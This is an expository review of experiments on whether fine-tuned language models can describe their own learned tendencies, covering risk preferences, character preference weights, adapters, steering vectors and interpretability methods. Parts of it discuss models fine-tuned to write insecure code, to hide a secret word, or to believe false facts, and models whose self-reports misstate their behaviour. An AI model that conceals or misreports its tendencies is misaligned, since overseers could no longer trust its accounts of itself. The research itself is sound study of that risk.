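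The researchers compared the reports with the learned weights, which might still reflect some of the model's common sense from before fine-tuning, so the calculation isn't quite exact. To check this, they asked for the same reports from models that had not been fine-tuned. Those reports had correlations of 0.10 and −0.01 with the learned weights, so common sense explains very little of the result.

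Another of their experiments shows that the correlation can mislead without this precaution. They asked the models about 100 new characters for whom they had instilled no preferences, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. GPT-4o's reports had a correlation of 0.46 with its choices, not far below the 0.54 for the instilled weights. Common sense could explain this figure, as with the untrained models of Atkinson and colleagues, so it is weak evidence that the model had any access to its own preferences.

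The design also addresses the possibility that training only made certain words more likely, since that would not produce the right five numbers, with the right signs, for each of 100 characters. The model could not have worked out the weights by silently making the decision first, because a single choice between two options reveals which one the model prefers but little about the five separate weights.

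The models may still have learned the association separately. Plunkett and colleagues say that they did not test whether the models introspect, and that training on the choices may have taught the models to give accurate reports as a side effect.

Using characters creates a further difficulty. The prompt says "Imagine you are Macbeth" both in training and when the model reports its weights. Macbeth's name can therefore serve as a label, as "City 50337" did in *Connecting the Dots*, and the model might have stored the weights as facts about Macbeth. Betley and colleagues' questions about "you" offered no such label. But using many characters would reveal whether the model was giving a stock answer, because an answer that fits Macbeth will usually be wrong for Thor.

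Training on correct reports improved the models' accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned the models on the true weights of 50 characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. The correlations between reported and actual weights rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For the new characters with no instilled preferences, similar training raised them from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The highest such correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of in studies of people is about 0.80. Atkinson and colleagues later reused the design, without any training on reports, to track how self-report develops.

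### An earlier failure

Older models did much worse, even on simpler rules. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) mostly used models that were available by mid-2023. In each task, the model had to label short strings of words as true or false according to whether they matched a rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'".

The researchers fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on such tasks and kept the ten kinds of rule it learned best. The model labelled more than 90% of strings correctly for these rules, including strings altered to reveal whether it had learned a slightly different rule, for instance by misspelling the key word. They then asked it to state the rule in its own words, and it never stated any of the ten correctly.

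The prompt still contained 32 labelled examples, so this was not a test of out-of-context reasoning. A reader could have inferred the rule from those examples alone, which should have made the task easier. When the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect statement of the rule, it did better than chance on six of the ten kinds of rule. For "does not start with" a given word, it chose correctly only 8% of the time, so its errors were systematic. Further fine-tuning on correct explanations of other rules raised its free-form score to 40% on one kind of rule, 15% on another and 5% on a third, but the score stayed at zero on the other seven.

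Sherburn and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that fine-tuning may have added only a simple classifier at the end of the network, which turned the final activations into a label. The rest of the model could not have used such a classifier to describe the rule. If they are right, training produced a separate habit instead of a variable that other parts of the model could read.

The failure may have had more to do with GPT-3 than with the task. With the examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, GPT-4 stated the rule correctly 72% of the time on the three kinds of rule it classified best, compared with 7% for GPT-3 on its own best three. GPT-4 had also been trained to follow instructions, which the researchers think explains some but not all of the gap.

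### A model that spelled HELLO

An informal experiment produced a more striking self-report, but the evidence is weaker. *A Novel Emergence of Meta-Awareness in LLM Fine-Tuning*, a LessWrong forum post by a user called rife, describes a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on ten examples. The reply in each example had five lines whose first letters spelled HELLO. For example, the lines of a reply about the discovery of gravity began with "History", "Every", "Legend", "Later" and "Observations". None of the examples mentioned the pattern.

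In a new conversation, rife asked the model what was special about its response pattern and told it to explain early in its reply. The model sometimes gave the answer in its second line: "Every line starts with the next letter in 'Hello.'" By then it had written only one complete line, starting with H, and the first word of the next, starting with E. The post argues that the model must have known the pattern before it had written enough to infer it.

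But the question had begun with "hello". A model that had learned to attend to the first letters of its lines might have guessed the word from that greeting and the letters H and E. One commenter on *A Novel Emergence of Meta-Awareness in LLM Fine-Tuning* tested this with a GPT-4o model that had not been fine-tuned, only instructed to pay attention to those letters. The model spelled HELLO when the question began with "hello", naming the word in its third line, and HOWDY when it began with "howdy", naming the word in its last line.

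Without the greeting, rife's fine-tuned model did not name the pattern before its third line. By then its lines had begun with H, E and L, from which HELLO is an easy guess. Less common words were harder to teach, and by rife's last update no model had named one. Another commenter proposed training a model to spell HELMET and checking whether it claimed to spell HELLO, which would show that it was guessing from the first letters. The best explanation is that the model inferred the pattern from its visible output, helped by the greeting. The post doesn't report how often the early answer occurred.

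In the discussion, one commenter also raised a puzzle about open-ended questions. To say what is special about its replies, a model apparently has to know how they differ from those it gave before fine-tuning, and it is unclear how it could know that. One reply was that the model need only notice that ordinary writers of English don't produce acrostics. The commenter answered that this wouldn't work for risk, because the text models learn from contains plenty of both cautious and reckless people. A model that volunteered "I take risks" when asked what was special about it would need some standard of comparison. Questions that name the two options, such as "risk or safety?", largely avoid this difficulty, since the model only has to say which way it leans.

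## What fine-tuning changes inside the model

Asking a fine-tuned model questions cannot settle whether its choices and its self-description depend on the same internal variable. Adapters make it easier to study the model's internals. Training an adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, so the adapter contains everything the model learned in fine-tuning, and researchers can compare the model's activations with the adapter on and off.

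### What an adapter can add

A weight matrix W turns a list of numbers x into another list, Wx. A LoRA adapter adds a second matrix to W:

ΔW = BA

If W is a d × k matrix and the adapter has rank r, then B is d × r and A is r × k. Training adjusts r(d + k) numbers instead of dk. The output becomes Wx + BAx, though in practice BAx is also multiplied by a fixed scaling factor.

In a rank-1 adapter, B is a single column and A a single row, so Ax is one number. Suppose B = (3, 4) and A = (1, −1). For the input x = (3, 1), Ax is 2 and the adapter adds (6, 8). For x = (1, 2), Ax is −1 and it adds (−3, −4). The additions can differ in size and sign, but every one is a multiple of B, so they all lie on the same line.

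*Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) treats matrix A as a measure of how strongly the text matches a concept, and matrix B as the direction in which to push the activations. A steering vector, by contrast, pushes equally hard on every input. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, draw the same contrast between a fixed vector and an adapter, whose addition can vary with the text.

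Cosine similarity measures how close two vectors are in direction, regardless of their length. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. For example, the cosine of (6, 8) and (−3, −4) is −1, which has an absolute value of 1. Any two additions from a rank-1 adapter must have an absolute cosine of 1, so finding this in such an adapter is not evidence of what it learned. If B has a second column, the absolute cosine can be lower. With (4, −3) as that column, the adapter can add (6, 8) to one input and (8, −6) to another, and the cosine of these is 0.

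### Rank-64 adapters that used one direction

Wang and colleagues trained rank-64 adapters on Gemma 3 12B, so the vectors the adapters added could have pointed anywhere in a 64-dimensional space. They used the risky or safe choices and the Locations and Functions tasks as training data.

Each layer of the model has an attention block, which moves information between pieces of text, and an MLP block, which processes each piece separately. Wang and colleagues put an adapter on the last matrix of a single MLP block and repeated the training with the adapter in different layers. For risk, the adapter worked best around layer 22, near the middle of the network, where it did as well as adapters in every layer. The best layer was 2 for the function 3x + 2 and 15 for the code name that stood for Tokyo.

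They then recorded the vector that the best adapter for each task added for each of 40 pieces of text. Half of the texts came from the end of a training example and half from the end of an unrelated passage about naval history. For each task, nearly all of the 780 pairs of vectors had an absolute cosine close to 1, whereas two random directions in 64 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.1. Each adapter therefore pushed along nearly the same line for the naval passage as for the training task.

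An earlier, informal study, *Interim research report: Mechanisms of awareness* (Engels, Nanda and Rajamanoharan, 2025), found the same with smaller adapters. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on part of a set of 288 multiple-choice questions. One question offered a meme certain to get 100 likes and another that would get either 1,000 or none. The model had to answer A or B, and the letter of the risky option varied, so training never rewarded a word such as "risk". The researchers then ran a passage about poetry through the model and compared the output of the layer-22 MLP block with and without the adapter trained on safe choices. Except at the first token, the differences all pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosines close to 1.

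Wang and colleagues describe the adapter as essentially adding a constant steering vector, and *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* repeats that description. The absolute cosines alone support a weaker claim, because they don't distinguish (6, 8) from (−3, −4), which points in the opposite direction. An adapter that pushed towards risk on some texts and towards safety on others would therefore pass the test. The poetry result is better evidence of a constant sign, because Engels and colleagues reported signed cosines. But cosines don't measure length, so the strength of the push could still vary with the text.

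A more direct test is to replace the adapter with a fixed vector. Wang and colleagues computed the vector's direction from the adapter's additions, either by rescaling the additions to the same length and averaging them or by taking their first principal component, the line along which they vary most. They set the vector's length to the average size of the additions along that direction. On the Functions task, the original model could also identify the function when this vector was added, though less reliably than with the adapter. A fixed vector can therefore reproduce much of the adapter's effect, even if what the adapter adds isn't perfectly constant.

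### Vectors trained from scratch

Wang and colleagues also trained steering vectors without any adapter. They froze the model's weights, started with a random vector of length 1, and adjusted it by gradient descent. They added the vector only at the last piece of text before the answer in the risk task, and only at the code name in Functions and Locations. On questions about the hidden fact or the tendency, these vectors did at least as well as the adapters, except in a task with a trigger, where both methods failed.

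This result makes it less plausible that the model learned its self-description separately from the tendency. Ordinary fine-tuning can change billions of weights, and some of those changes might affect only the self-description. A steering vector has only a few thousand numbers, and training adjusts them only in ways that affect the answer to a multiple-choice question. If the vector also changes the self-description, that change almost certainly comes from adjustments that helped the model give the answers it was trained to give.

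The vector could still start two unrelated processes in later layers, one that selects gambles and one that retrieves a description of a risk-taker. The shared-variable claim is that the choices and the report depend on a common state, and it is debatable whether a vector that feeds two unrelated processes counts as such a state. It would at least pass the test of removing the cause, since removing the vector removes both effects.

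The success of these vectors seems to conflict with Kocielnik and colleagues' finding that vectors made from choices in two games barely affected questionnaire answers. Those games were narrow, and the methods also differed, since Wang and colleagues used gradient descent to search for a vector that produced the choices.

### Reading a vector as words

A language model scores each word in its vocabulary by comparing its final activations with a stored vector for that word. Researchers can make the same comparison with a steering vector, a technique known as the logit lens. The ten highest-scoring words for the vector that Wang and colleagues extracted from the safe-choice adapter included "cautious", "lowering", and words for "reduce" or "less" in Chinese, Japanese, Kannada and Russian. The vector therefore seems to match a meaning rather than an English word. Engels and colleagues found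 "thrilling", "thrill" and "exhilarating" among the lowest-scoring words for their own version of the vector.

However, the matches are weak. The highest score was 0.08 in Wang and colleagues' list and about 0.10 in Engels and colleagues' list, which reports the score as a similarity. Vectors for other tasks could not be read this way. The words nearest to the vector for Tokyo included "teger", "URI" and "engender". A vector can evidently carry information about a city without resembling any word for it, as we would expect if later layers transform the vector before the model chooses a word.

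The risk vectors trained from scratch were also harder to interpret than those extracted from adapters. The nearest word to Engels and colleagues' trained safety vector was "titleImageUrl", although a Chinese word for "reduce" came fourth. This vector still predicted the safe choices in new questions more accurately than the layer-22 adapter did. The difference in interpretability is one of degree, since Wang and colleagues found many interpretable words for their trained vectors.

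### Different vectors with the same effect

The success of such small changes fits Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that training activates a concept the model's circuits already use. If the concept were new, training would also have to build circuits to use it, and a few thousand numbers could hardly encode both.

Work on mathematics points the same way, but much of the argument depends on an assumption. Sinii and colleagues trained one fixed vector for each layer and left the original weights unchanged. On school-level word problems, the vectors raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 66% to 87%, the same as training all its weights. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model specialised for mathematics, the vectors reached 80%, compared with 86% for full training and 85% for adapters. Sinii and colleagues conclude that training mostly amplifies skills the model already has. But they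 explicitly assume that a vector can only amplify existing features, so the experiment can't test that assumption.

Even if training finds an existing concept, it does not arrive at the same vector each time. For a code name, the obvious candidate vector is the activations for "London" minus the activations for "City 12345", and vectors made this way work when added in early layers. But on Functions, Wang and colleagues found that the learned vectors had very low cosine similarity with the obvious ones, and that vectors learned from different random starts had low similarity with each other. For risk, Engels and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 between the vector trained from scratch and the one extracted from the adapter.

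Despite these differences, the vectors may work through the same concept. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers and the later layers respond only to the first. Adding (1, 10) or (1, −10) would then have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is −0.98. Engels and colleagues suggest that many equivalent directions exist for steering towards safety, and link to a forum post that reports more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors for making a model write code.

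Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general version of this argument. For small changes, the effect of a vector v on the model's word scores is approximately Jv, where the matrix J describes how sensitive the scores are to each activation. If some other vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Whenever such a v₀ exists, infinitely many different vectors are equivalent, and nobody can tell from the model's output which of them is the model's "real" direction for a trait.

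Their experiments support the practical point better than the strict mathematical one. They steered two models towards traits such as formality and politeness, using vectors made by two methods. The cosines between the two vectors for a trait ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. Two vectors that had little effect would also produce similar scores, so this comparison is informative only where both vectors had a clear effect. In another test, they added a perpendicular vector of the same length to the original one. For truthfulness in the Qwen model, this moved the word scores by 118 units, slightly more than the original vector's 113. The perpendicular vector therefore affected the later layers, even though it changed the measured trait little on average.

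This makes the learned vector itself unlikely to be the variable in the shared-variable claim. If the variable exists, it is more likely to be something that later layers compute and that many different vectors can set to the same value. A low cosine similarity between two vectors is therefore also weak evidence that they act on different variables.

### Self-report from a single rank-1 adapter

Bozoukov and colleagues tested how little fine-tuning is enough for a model to describe its tendency. They trained a rank-1 adapter on the last matrix of one MLP block, then asked the model about the tendency. They used Gemma 2 9B for risk, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B for insecure code, and Gemma 2 27B for the word game, in which the secret word was either "ring" or "spring". They then replaced the adapter with a vector extracted from what it added, or with one they trained directly on the desired answers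 from the training set. The table shows the share of answers they classified as self-aware, meaning consistent with the training.

| What they added to the model | Risk | Insecure code | Word game, "ring" | Word game, "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-rank adapters in all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
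| Vector trained from scratch | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

A single vector did about as well as the rank-1 adapter in every column. Adapters in all layers had a clear advantage only in the word game, which Bozoukov and colleagues attribute to the game's greater complexity. The game also requires the model to report a particular word, whereas the questions about risk and code mostly require it to say which of two ways it leans.

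The rank-1 adapter's scores are probably somewhat inflated, because they come from the best-performing layer for each task (layer 19 for risk, layer 6 for code and layer 16 for the word game). Bozoukov and colleagues also multiplied the adapter's output by 256, compared with a factor of 1 or less for the all-layer adapters. The comparison shows that additions along one line can be enough if they are large, but not how large they are in ordinary fine-tuning.

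A low-rank adapter may not be enough for other kinds of self-report. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to explain their own behaviour on exam questions that contained hints. The training also changed that behaviour at every adapter rank tested, from 32 to 256, but only adapters of sufficiently high rank produced explanations that fitted the changed behaviour better than the original. This task, unlike the gambling case, trained the models on explanations. It also required the models' explanations to follow a change in behaviour that the training labels did not reflect.

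Bozoukov and colleagues' table has no row for the untrained model, which is its main weakness. Gemma 2 27B would pick the right secret word from a list of ten 10% of the time by guessing, but other questions in the set have no obvious chance level. An untrained coding model might also sometimes describe its code as vulnerable. Wang and colleagues included the untrained model in their comparison, and Engels and colleagues trained both safe and risky versions, so the basic result for risk doesn't depend on this table.

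### Separate directions for risk and code

Bozoukov and colleagues next asked whether the risk and insecure-code tasks shared a direction. They trained a separate copy of the same Qwen model on each task to compare the resulting vectors. If fine-tuning switched on a general self-awareness variable, the two vectors should be similar, and each should work on the other task's questions.

| Type of vector | Cosine between risk and code vectors | Risk vector, code questions | Code vector, risk questions |
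|---|---|---|---|
| Column B of the adapter | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Extracted from additions | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Trained from scratch | −0.01 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The last two columns give the share of answers that fitted the training for the other task. All three cosines are almost exactly zero. When Bozoukov and colleagues compared vectors of different types, such as the risk adapter's B with the extracted code vector, the cosines ranged from −0.27 to 0.19.

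Wang and colleagues found low cosine similarity even between vectors trained on the same function from different random starts, so a low cosine similarity between the risk and code vectors doesn't establish that the two use different variables. To interpret it, we would need to know how similar two risk vectors from separate training runs are.

Two of the reported figures are also hard to reconcile. The risk adapter's B has a cosine of 0.02 with the code adapter's B but −0.27 with the extracted code vector. Everything a rank-1 adapter adds lies on the line through its B, so a vector extracted from those additions should match B except in sign and length, and the two cosines should have the same absolute value. Bozoukov and colleagues may have measured the additions at a different point in the network, after other computations had changed them, but then the vectors are not directly comparable.

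A further test removed from each risk vector the part that pointed along a code vector. The steered model still gave answers that fitted risk training 92–100% of the time. This was almost bound to happen, because removing a component with a cosine of c leaves √(1 − c²) of a vector's length, which is 96% even for a cosine of −0.27. Removing the risk component from each code vector left the code scores at 82–87%.

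The transfer results are better evidence because they measure effects rather than angles. A risk vector produced answers that fitted risk training nearly every time, while a code vector did so only 10–11% of the time in the same model. This comparison partly makes up for the missing untrained baseline, since it shows that not every trained vector makes the model call itself risk-seeking. It also counts against the idea that fine-tuning on bad behaviour makes a model admit to faults of every kind. It is unclear whether the 18–22% for risk vectors on code questions is a small amount of transfer or what the model would have said anyway.

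The evidence therefore favours a separate variable for each trait over a single variable for self-awareness. The model may still use a common process to put those variables into words. Even a perfect general ability to report tendencies would not make a risk vector produce the answer "insecure", because a model that takes risks but writes secure code should say that its code is secure. Under Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, the original model would already have this ability, and fine-tuning would change only the tendencies it reports.

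### Whether the vector changes a self-description or a vocabulary

Engels and colleagues measured how much higher the model scored a risky answer than a safe one, so a vector that only makes words about risk more likely could explain their results.

In one relevant control, they rewrote their ten questions about the model to remove the word "you" and make them more objective, and the results changed little. They took this as evidence that the model doesn't use a special self-awareness mechanism. The result also fits the view that the vector shifts the model's answers to any question about risk, not just questions about the model. But the model can still answer a question without "you" by giving its own preference, so the result doesn't show that the vector would change the model's description of somebody else.

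The training setup is some evidence that the vectors do more than make the word "risky" more likely. The training answers were single letters in random order, so a vector that only did that would not have helped the model choose between them. The vector had to affect how the model compared the options, and the trained vectors could do this even when few of their nearest words concerned risk. But a more general push towards the concept of risk would also fit both facts, and neither study rules that out.

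Engels and colleagues also looked for signs of a separate mechanism for self-description by adding the vector at each layer in turn. They used four sets of ten questions: those about the model, the versions without "you", choices in the training format and choices in a new format. The vector affected answers to all four sets at roughly the same layers, although the effect on answers about the model may have come slightly later. They inferred that self-description did not seem to happen in a different MLP block from the choice. A commenter on their report objected that self-description might still require something else, and a member of the team agreed that the evidence was not conclusive. Two separate processes in the later layers would also produce this pattern if both used the same part of the activations.

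### Whether ordinary training relies on such a vector

Adding a vector and observing both effects shows that the vector is sufficient to produce them. It doesn't show that a model uses such a vector when fine-tuning can change all its weights. Wang and colleagues have stronger evidence for the single-layer adapters, since almost everything those adapters added lay along one line. But they chose to train at only one layer, and an adapter there can influence the model's choices only through what it adds at that layer. Training throughout the network could spread a tendency over many layers, or produce separate tendencies for choices about money and about surgery.

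Removing the suspected direction from a model whose weights were all fine-tuned would show whether the model's choices and self-reports depend on that direction, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Bozoukov and colleagues did this.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a similar test on other kinds of fine-tuning. They collected 33 models that researchers had trained for narrow purposes, such as believing a false fact about baking or giving risky financial advice. They compared each model's activations on random web text with those of its original version, and averaged the difference over the first few tokens. This average often revealed the subject of the training, even though the text was unrelated to it. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the words associated with the difference included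 "stocks", "options" and "investments". When they amplified this difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about making high returns.

They then tested whether the models relied on these shifts. In three small models trained on false facts, they replaced only the part of the activations that lay along the direction of the shift, using the original model's values. The models became worse at predicting their training documents, and the effect was much larger than for comparison directions made from pairs of ordinary activations. Two of the three became better at predicting unrelated text. The fine-tuned models therefore relied on the shift to some extent. But the test measured only how well they predicted documents, so it doesn't show whether a self-report would also have changed.

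Minder and colleagues think that these shifts are a form of overfitting. When every training example concerns the same subject, a model can improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time, even when the text is about something else. In the risk data, every example is a choice, and the answer always favors the same attitude to risk. This could explain why Wang and colleagues' adapters made the same addition when the model read a passage about Nelson as when it read a choice between a gamble and a sure sum.

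More varied training weakened the effect. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents greatly reduced the readable traces, and with two unrelated documents for each training document, steering with the difference barely changed the text. Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well, but the other two models mostly kept them. The broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no detectable trace. A strong constant vector may therefore be typical of narrow experiments on self-report, but much less typical of the training that gives most models their tendencies.

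## When self-report appears during training

The experiments so far mostly compared models before and after fine-tuning. Following one model through its training can also show whether its choices and self-reports improve together, as they should if fine-tuning formed a single variable that drove both from the start. Atkinson and colleagues found a model that chose well long before it could describe its choices, and they compared its internals at the two stages to find out what had changed.

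Atkinson and colleagues adopted a task from Plunkett and colleagues, in which a model makes choices for fictitious characters with random preferences. Singh and colleagues describe Plunkett and colleagues' finding as the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature. But it came from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, whose weights are not public, so outside researchers could not examine the models' internals. Atkinson and colleagues used open-weight models instead.

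### The choices and the weights behind them

There were again 100 characters, each with five random weights, and an option's score was the weighted sum of its attributes. Prometheus, for example, chose between hotels that differed in distance from the city centre, room size, guest rating, noise and age. The researchers rescaled each character's weights so that the largest in absolute value was 100 or −100, and rescaled each attribute so that the lowest value in its range was 0 and the highest was 1.

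Two attributes are enough to show how this works. Suppose Prometheus gives room size a weight of 100 and noise a weight of −40. The first hotel is at 0.3 on the size scale and 0.9 on the noise scale, and the second is at 0.2 and 0.1. Their scores are

100 × 0.3 − 40 × 0.9 = −6

100 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.1 = 16

Prometheus chooses the second hotel, which is slightly smaller but much quieter. The training example contains only the two descriptions and the letter of the hotel he chose, and it would be the same even if Prometheus disliked large rooms. With a size weight of −100 instead of 100, the hotels would score −66 and −24, and he would still choose the second.

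The analysis compares three sets of weights for each character. The target weights generated the training choices. The behavioural weights come from a logistic regression on the model's own decisions, 16 per character. The researchers fitted the regression to the probability of each option, because a choice made with 98% probability is stronger evidence of a preference than one made with 52%. The reported weights are the averages of 24 self-reports from separate conversations.

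Two correlations summarise the results. Decision performance is the correlation between target and behavioural weights, and faithfulness is the correlation between behavioural and reported weights. A model that learned the wrong weight for noise, and reported that weight, would score lower on decision performance but not on faithfulness.

Each correlation is computed from only five pairs of numbers, so it can easily be high by luck. If the numbers were unrelated, it would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Averaging over 100 characters reduces this to about 0.05, so an average faithfulness of 0.25 is clearly above zero, although chance could easily produce the same figure for Prometheus alone.

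### The delay in Qwen3-32B

In the main experiment, the researchers trained rank-8 adapters in every layer of Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 family. They saved copies of the adapters, called checkpoints, during training.

| Checkpoint | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

If the checkpoint numbers count training steps of 32 examples each, the model had seen about 320 choices per character at the first checkpoint and 960 at the second. Between these checkpoints, its choices improved moderately and its reports far more. No training example asked for a report, so the reports improved as a side effect of further training on choices.

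Faithfulness began at a moderate level, probably because of common sense, collapsed early in training and then recovered. Training on random preferences soon changed the model's choices, and faithfulness most likely collapsed because the model's reports did not change with them. Common sense cannot explain the recovery, because the preference weights were random.

This run's final score may not be typical, because the researchers selected the run partly for good self-reports. They tried 15 combinations of training settings and kept the one with the highest average of decision performance and faithfulness after 2,000 steps. With their original settings, the 32B model only began to recover its initial level of faithfulness. Selection alone can't explain a score of 0.83, since luck would almost never produce an average so far above zero. But a developer who trained a model on choices without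 checking its reports might well end up with a less faithful model.

In this model, the delay rules out the simplest version of the shared-variable claim, that whatever drives the choices is available to self-report as soon as it forms. Two other versions remain possible. Training might first store the preferences where they affect only the choices and later move them to where they also affect self-report, or it might first build a separate habit for choosing and later replace it with something used for both choosing and self-report.

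However, self-reports don't always lag behind behaviour. When Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o to use words beginning with vowels, its self-reports of this tendency peaked early and had mostly faded by the time the tendency was strong.

### Smaller models, Gemma 4 and written reasoning

Atkinson and colleagues also trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. All four eventually reached a decision performance of about 0.9, so even the smallest could learn 500 random preferences well enough to act on them. Only the 32B model showed any recovery in faithfulness.

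The 4B and 8B models ended up with clearly negative faithfulness, meaning that they tended to report the opposite of what they did. For instance, they claimed to prefer noisy hotels for a character but chose quiet ones. A model with no information about its preferences would score around zero, because its reports would be unrelated to its choices. Common sense can't produce a consistent correlation of either sign with random weights, so what the models learned must have affected their reports, but with the wrong sign. In principle, such a report could be grounded without being faithful, if it came from the same internal state as the choices but described that state incorrectly.

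The delay did not recur in Google's Gemma 4 family. The researchers sampled 15 training configurations across two sizes, E4B and 31B, and faithfulness either rose together with decision performance or stayed low throughout. Some of the 31B runs reached at least 0.9 in decision performance and 0.8 in faithfulness. All other runs with decision performance of at least 0.9 had a faithfulness of 0.3 or less.

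The Gemma results suggest that training can produce at least two solutions to the same task, only one of which supports accurate reports. Qwen3-32B moved from one to the other, while each Gemma run apparently ended with one. The empty range between 0.3 and 0.8 supports this reading, though there were only 15 configurations. A gradual delay repeated across families would instead have suggested that self-report needs a certain amount of training. In both families, good choices didn't guarantee good reports, and in these experiments only models with more than 30 billion weights gave accurate reports when the researchers trained all layers.

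Qwen3 can also write out its reasoning before it answers. In the main experiments, the researchers turned this mode off during training and testing. When they turned it on for testing only, at 19 checkpoints of the 32B run, faithfulness stayed comparatively high throughout, without the early collapse. This was a single run, and the researchers give no estimate of its uncertainty.

The model may have used its written reasoning to imagine some choices and then inferred the weights from them. That would be inference from visible output, which the shared-variable claim does not require. If so, the model already had the information for a correct report at checkpoint 1000 but could not use it in a direct answer. A trained reporting adapter may also give access to such information. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* found that reports from such an adapter tracked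 a behaviour as the model acquired it, although it studied different behaviours, such as answering in French after a trigger.

### Where the adapter stores the preferences

A layer can use only what earlier layers have computed for the text so far. Suppose a model turns a preference into a number around layer 40 of 64. A preference that enters the activations at layer 35 can influence the reported number, while one that enters at layer 50 comes too late to do so but can still affect the choice between A and B. Atkinson and colleagues propose that faithful reports appear once training has stored the preferences in layers early enough for the model's existing mechanisms of description to use them.

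They first tested this by switching off parts of the two Qwen3-32B adapters. One series of tests switched off the adapter in all layers before a certain point, and the other in all layers after it. They moved the point through the network and measured how well the model's choices and reports still matched the target weights. For each score, they noted the layer at which it was halfway between its values at the two ends of the network. These halfway points came five to six layers earlier for the faithful checkpoint than for the unfaithful one. The best Gemma 4 31B adapter also stored its preferences early, even though its faithfulness had risen without a delay.

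The two Qwen checkpoints differ in their reports, but the later one also had three times as much training. Adapters might shift towards earlier layers as training continues without affecting self-report. To test whether the adapters' location affects self-report, the researchers had to control it themselves.

Qwen3-14B could not report its preferences faithfully when the researchers trained adapters in all 40 of its layers. They then trained adapters in only the first 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35 layers. With 10 or more layers, the model reached a decision performance of at least 0.75. With 10, 15 or 20, its reports were also much more faithful than when training could change later layers too.

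Fewer trainable layers also mean fewer trainable weights, which might by itself have led to a more general solution. To check this, the researchers reversed the experiment and trained only the later layers. Faithfulness was negative when they froze the first 5, 10 or 15 layers, and about zero when they froze the first 20 or more. The clearest comparison is between the first 20 layers and the last 20, which have the same number of adapter weights. Of these two, only training the first 20 produced faithful reports.

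This is the best evidence in the study that location affects self-report, because the researchers set the location instead of observing it. It doesn't identify the mechanism that reads the preferences, and the researchers had to use a smaller model instead of the one that showed the delay.

The freezing experiments may also help explain the small models' inverted reports. The 14B model gave inverted reports too when its late layers were trainable, so Atkinson and colleagues speculate that it forms two representations of the preferences, a faithful one in early layers and an unfaithful one in late layers, and that the 4B and 8B models form only the unfaithful one. The results of the reversed experiment fit this only partly. If late layers alone caused the inversion, it should also have appeared when only the last 20 layers were trainable, but faithfulness was then about zero. The inversion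 seems to require changes in the middle of the network as well as near the end.

If the location account is right, a model can learn a tendency in a part of the network that its self-descriptions cannot draw on. A model that describes itself as cautious may then have learned to gamble without concealing anything. Sherburn and colleagues similarly guess that GPT-3 could not state its rules because it had learned them as a classifier at the very end of the network. The account also fits the finding that single steering vectors for risk work near the middle of the network, where they could still affect both the model's choices and its self-descriptions.

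### Estimating which parts matter

Choices and reports could use different parts of the adapter even if their timing and location were similar. To check, the researchers needed to know how much each part contributed to each task.

The standard way to measure this is activation patching. A researcher runs a model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and measures how much the answer changes. In a common example, the first prompt begins "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the second replaces the second "John" with "Mary". If copying the activation changes the answer from "John" to "Mary", the activation must contain information about who gave the bag.

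Every activation needs its own run, which is too slow for a large model. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a faster estimate, which uses the same gradients as training but applies them to activations. If an activation would change from a to a′, and the gradient g is the rate at which the output changes with that activation, the estimated effect is

(a′ − a) × g.

Two ordinary runs and one backward pass then give estimates for every activation. Nanda estimated that this would be about 30,000 times faster than patching each attention head at each position, for GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt.

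The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly, which is often false. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for the connections between a model's parts, and the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects. Nanda recommends the technique for finding hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means.

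One cause of error is a flat gradient. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as an activation goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for any higher value. If the activation is 3, the gradient is zero, so the estimated effect of removing the activation is also zero, but removing it actually lowers the output from 1 to 0. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) addressed this with integrated gradients, an existing technique that averages the gradient over the path between two activation values. Between 0 and 3, the gradient is 1 for a third of the path and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/3. Multiplying this by the change of 3 gives an effect of 1, which matches the actual drop.

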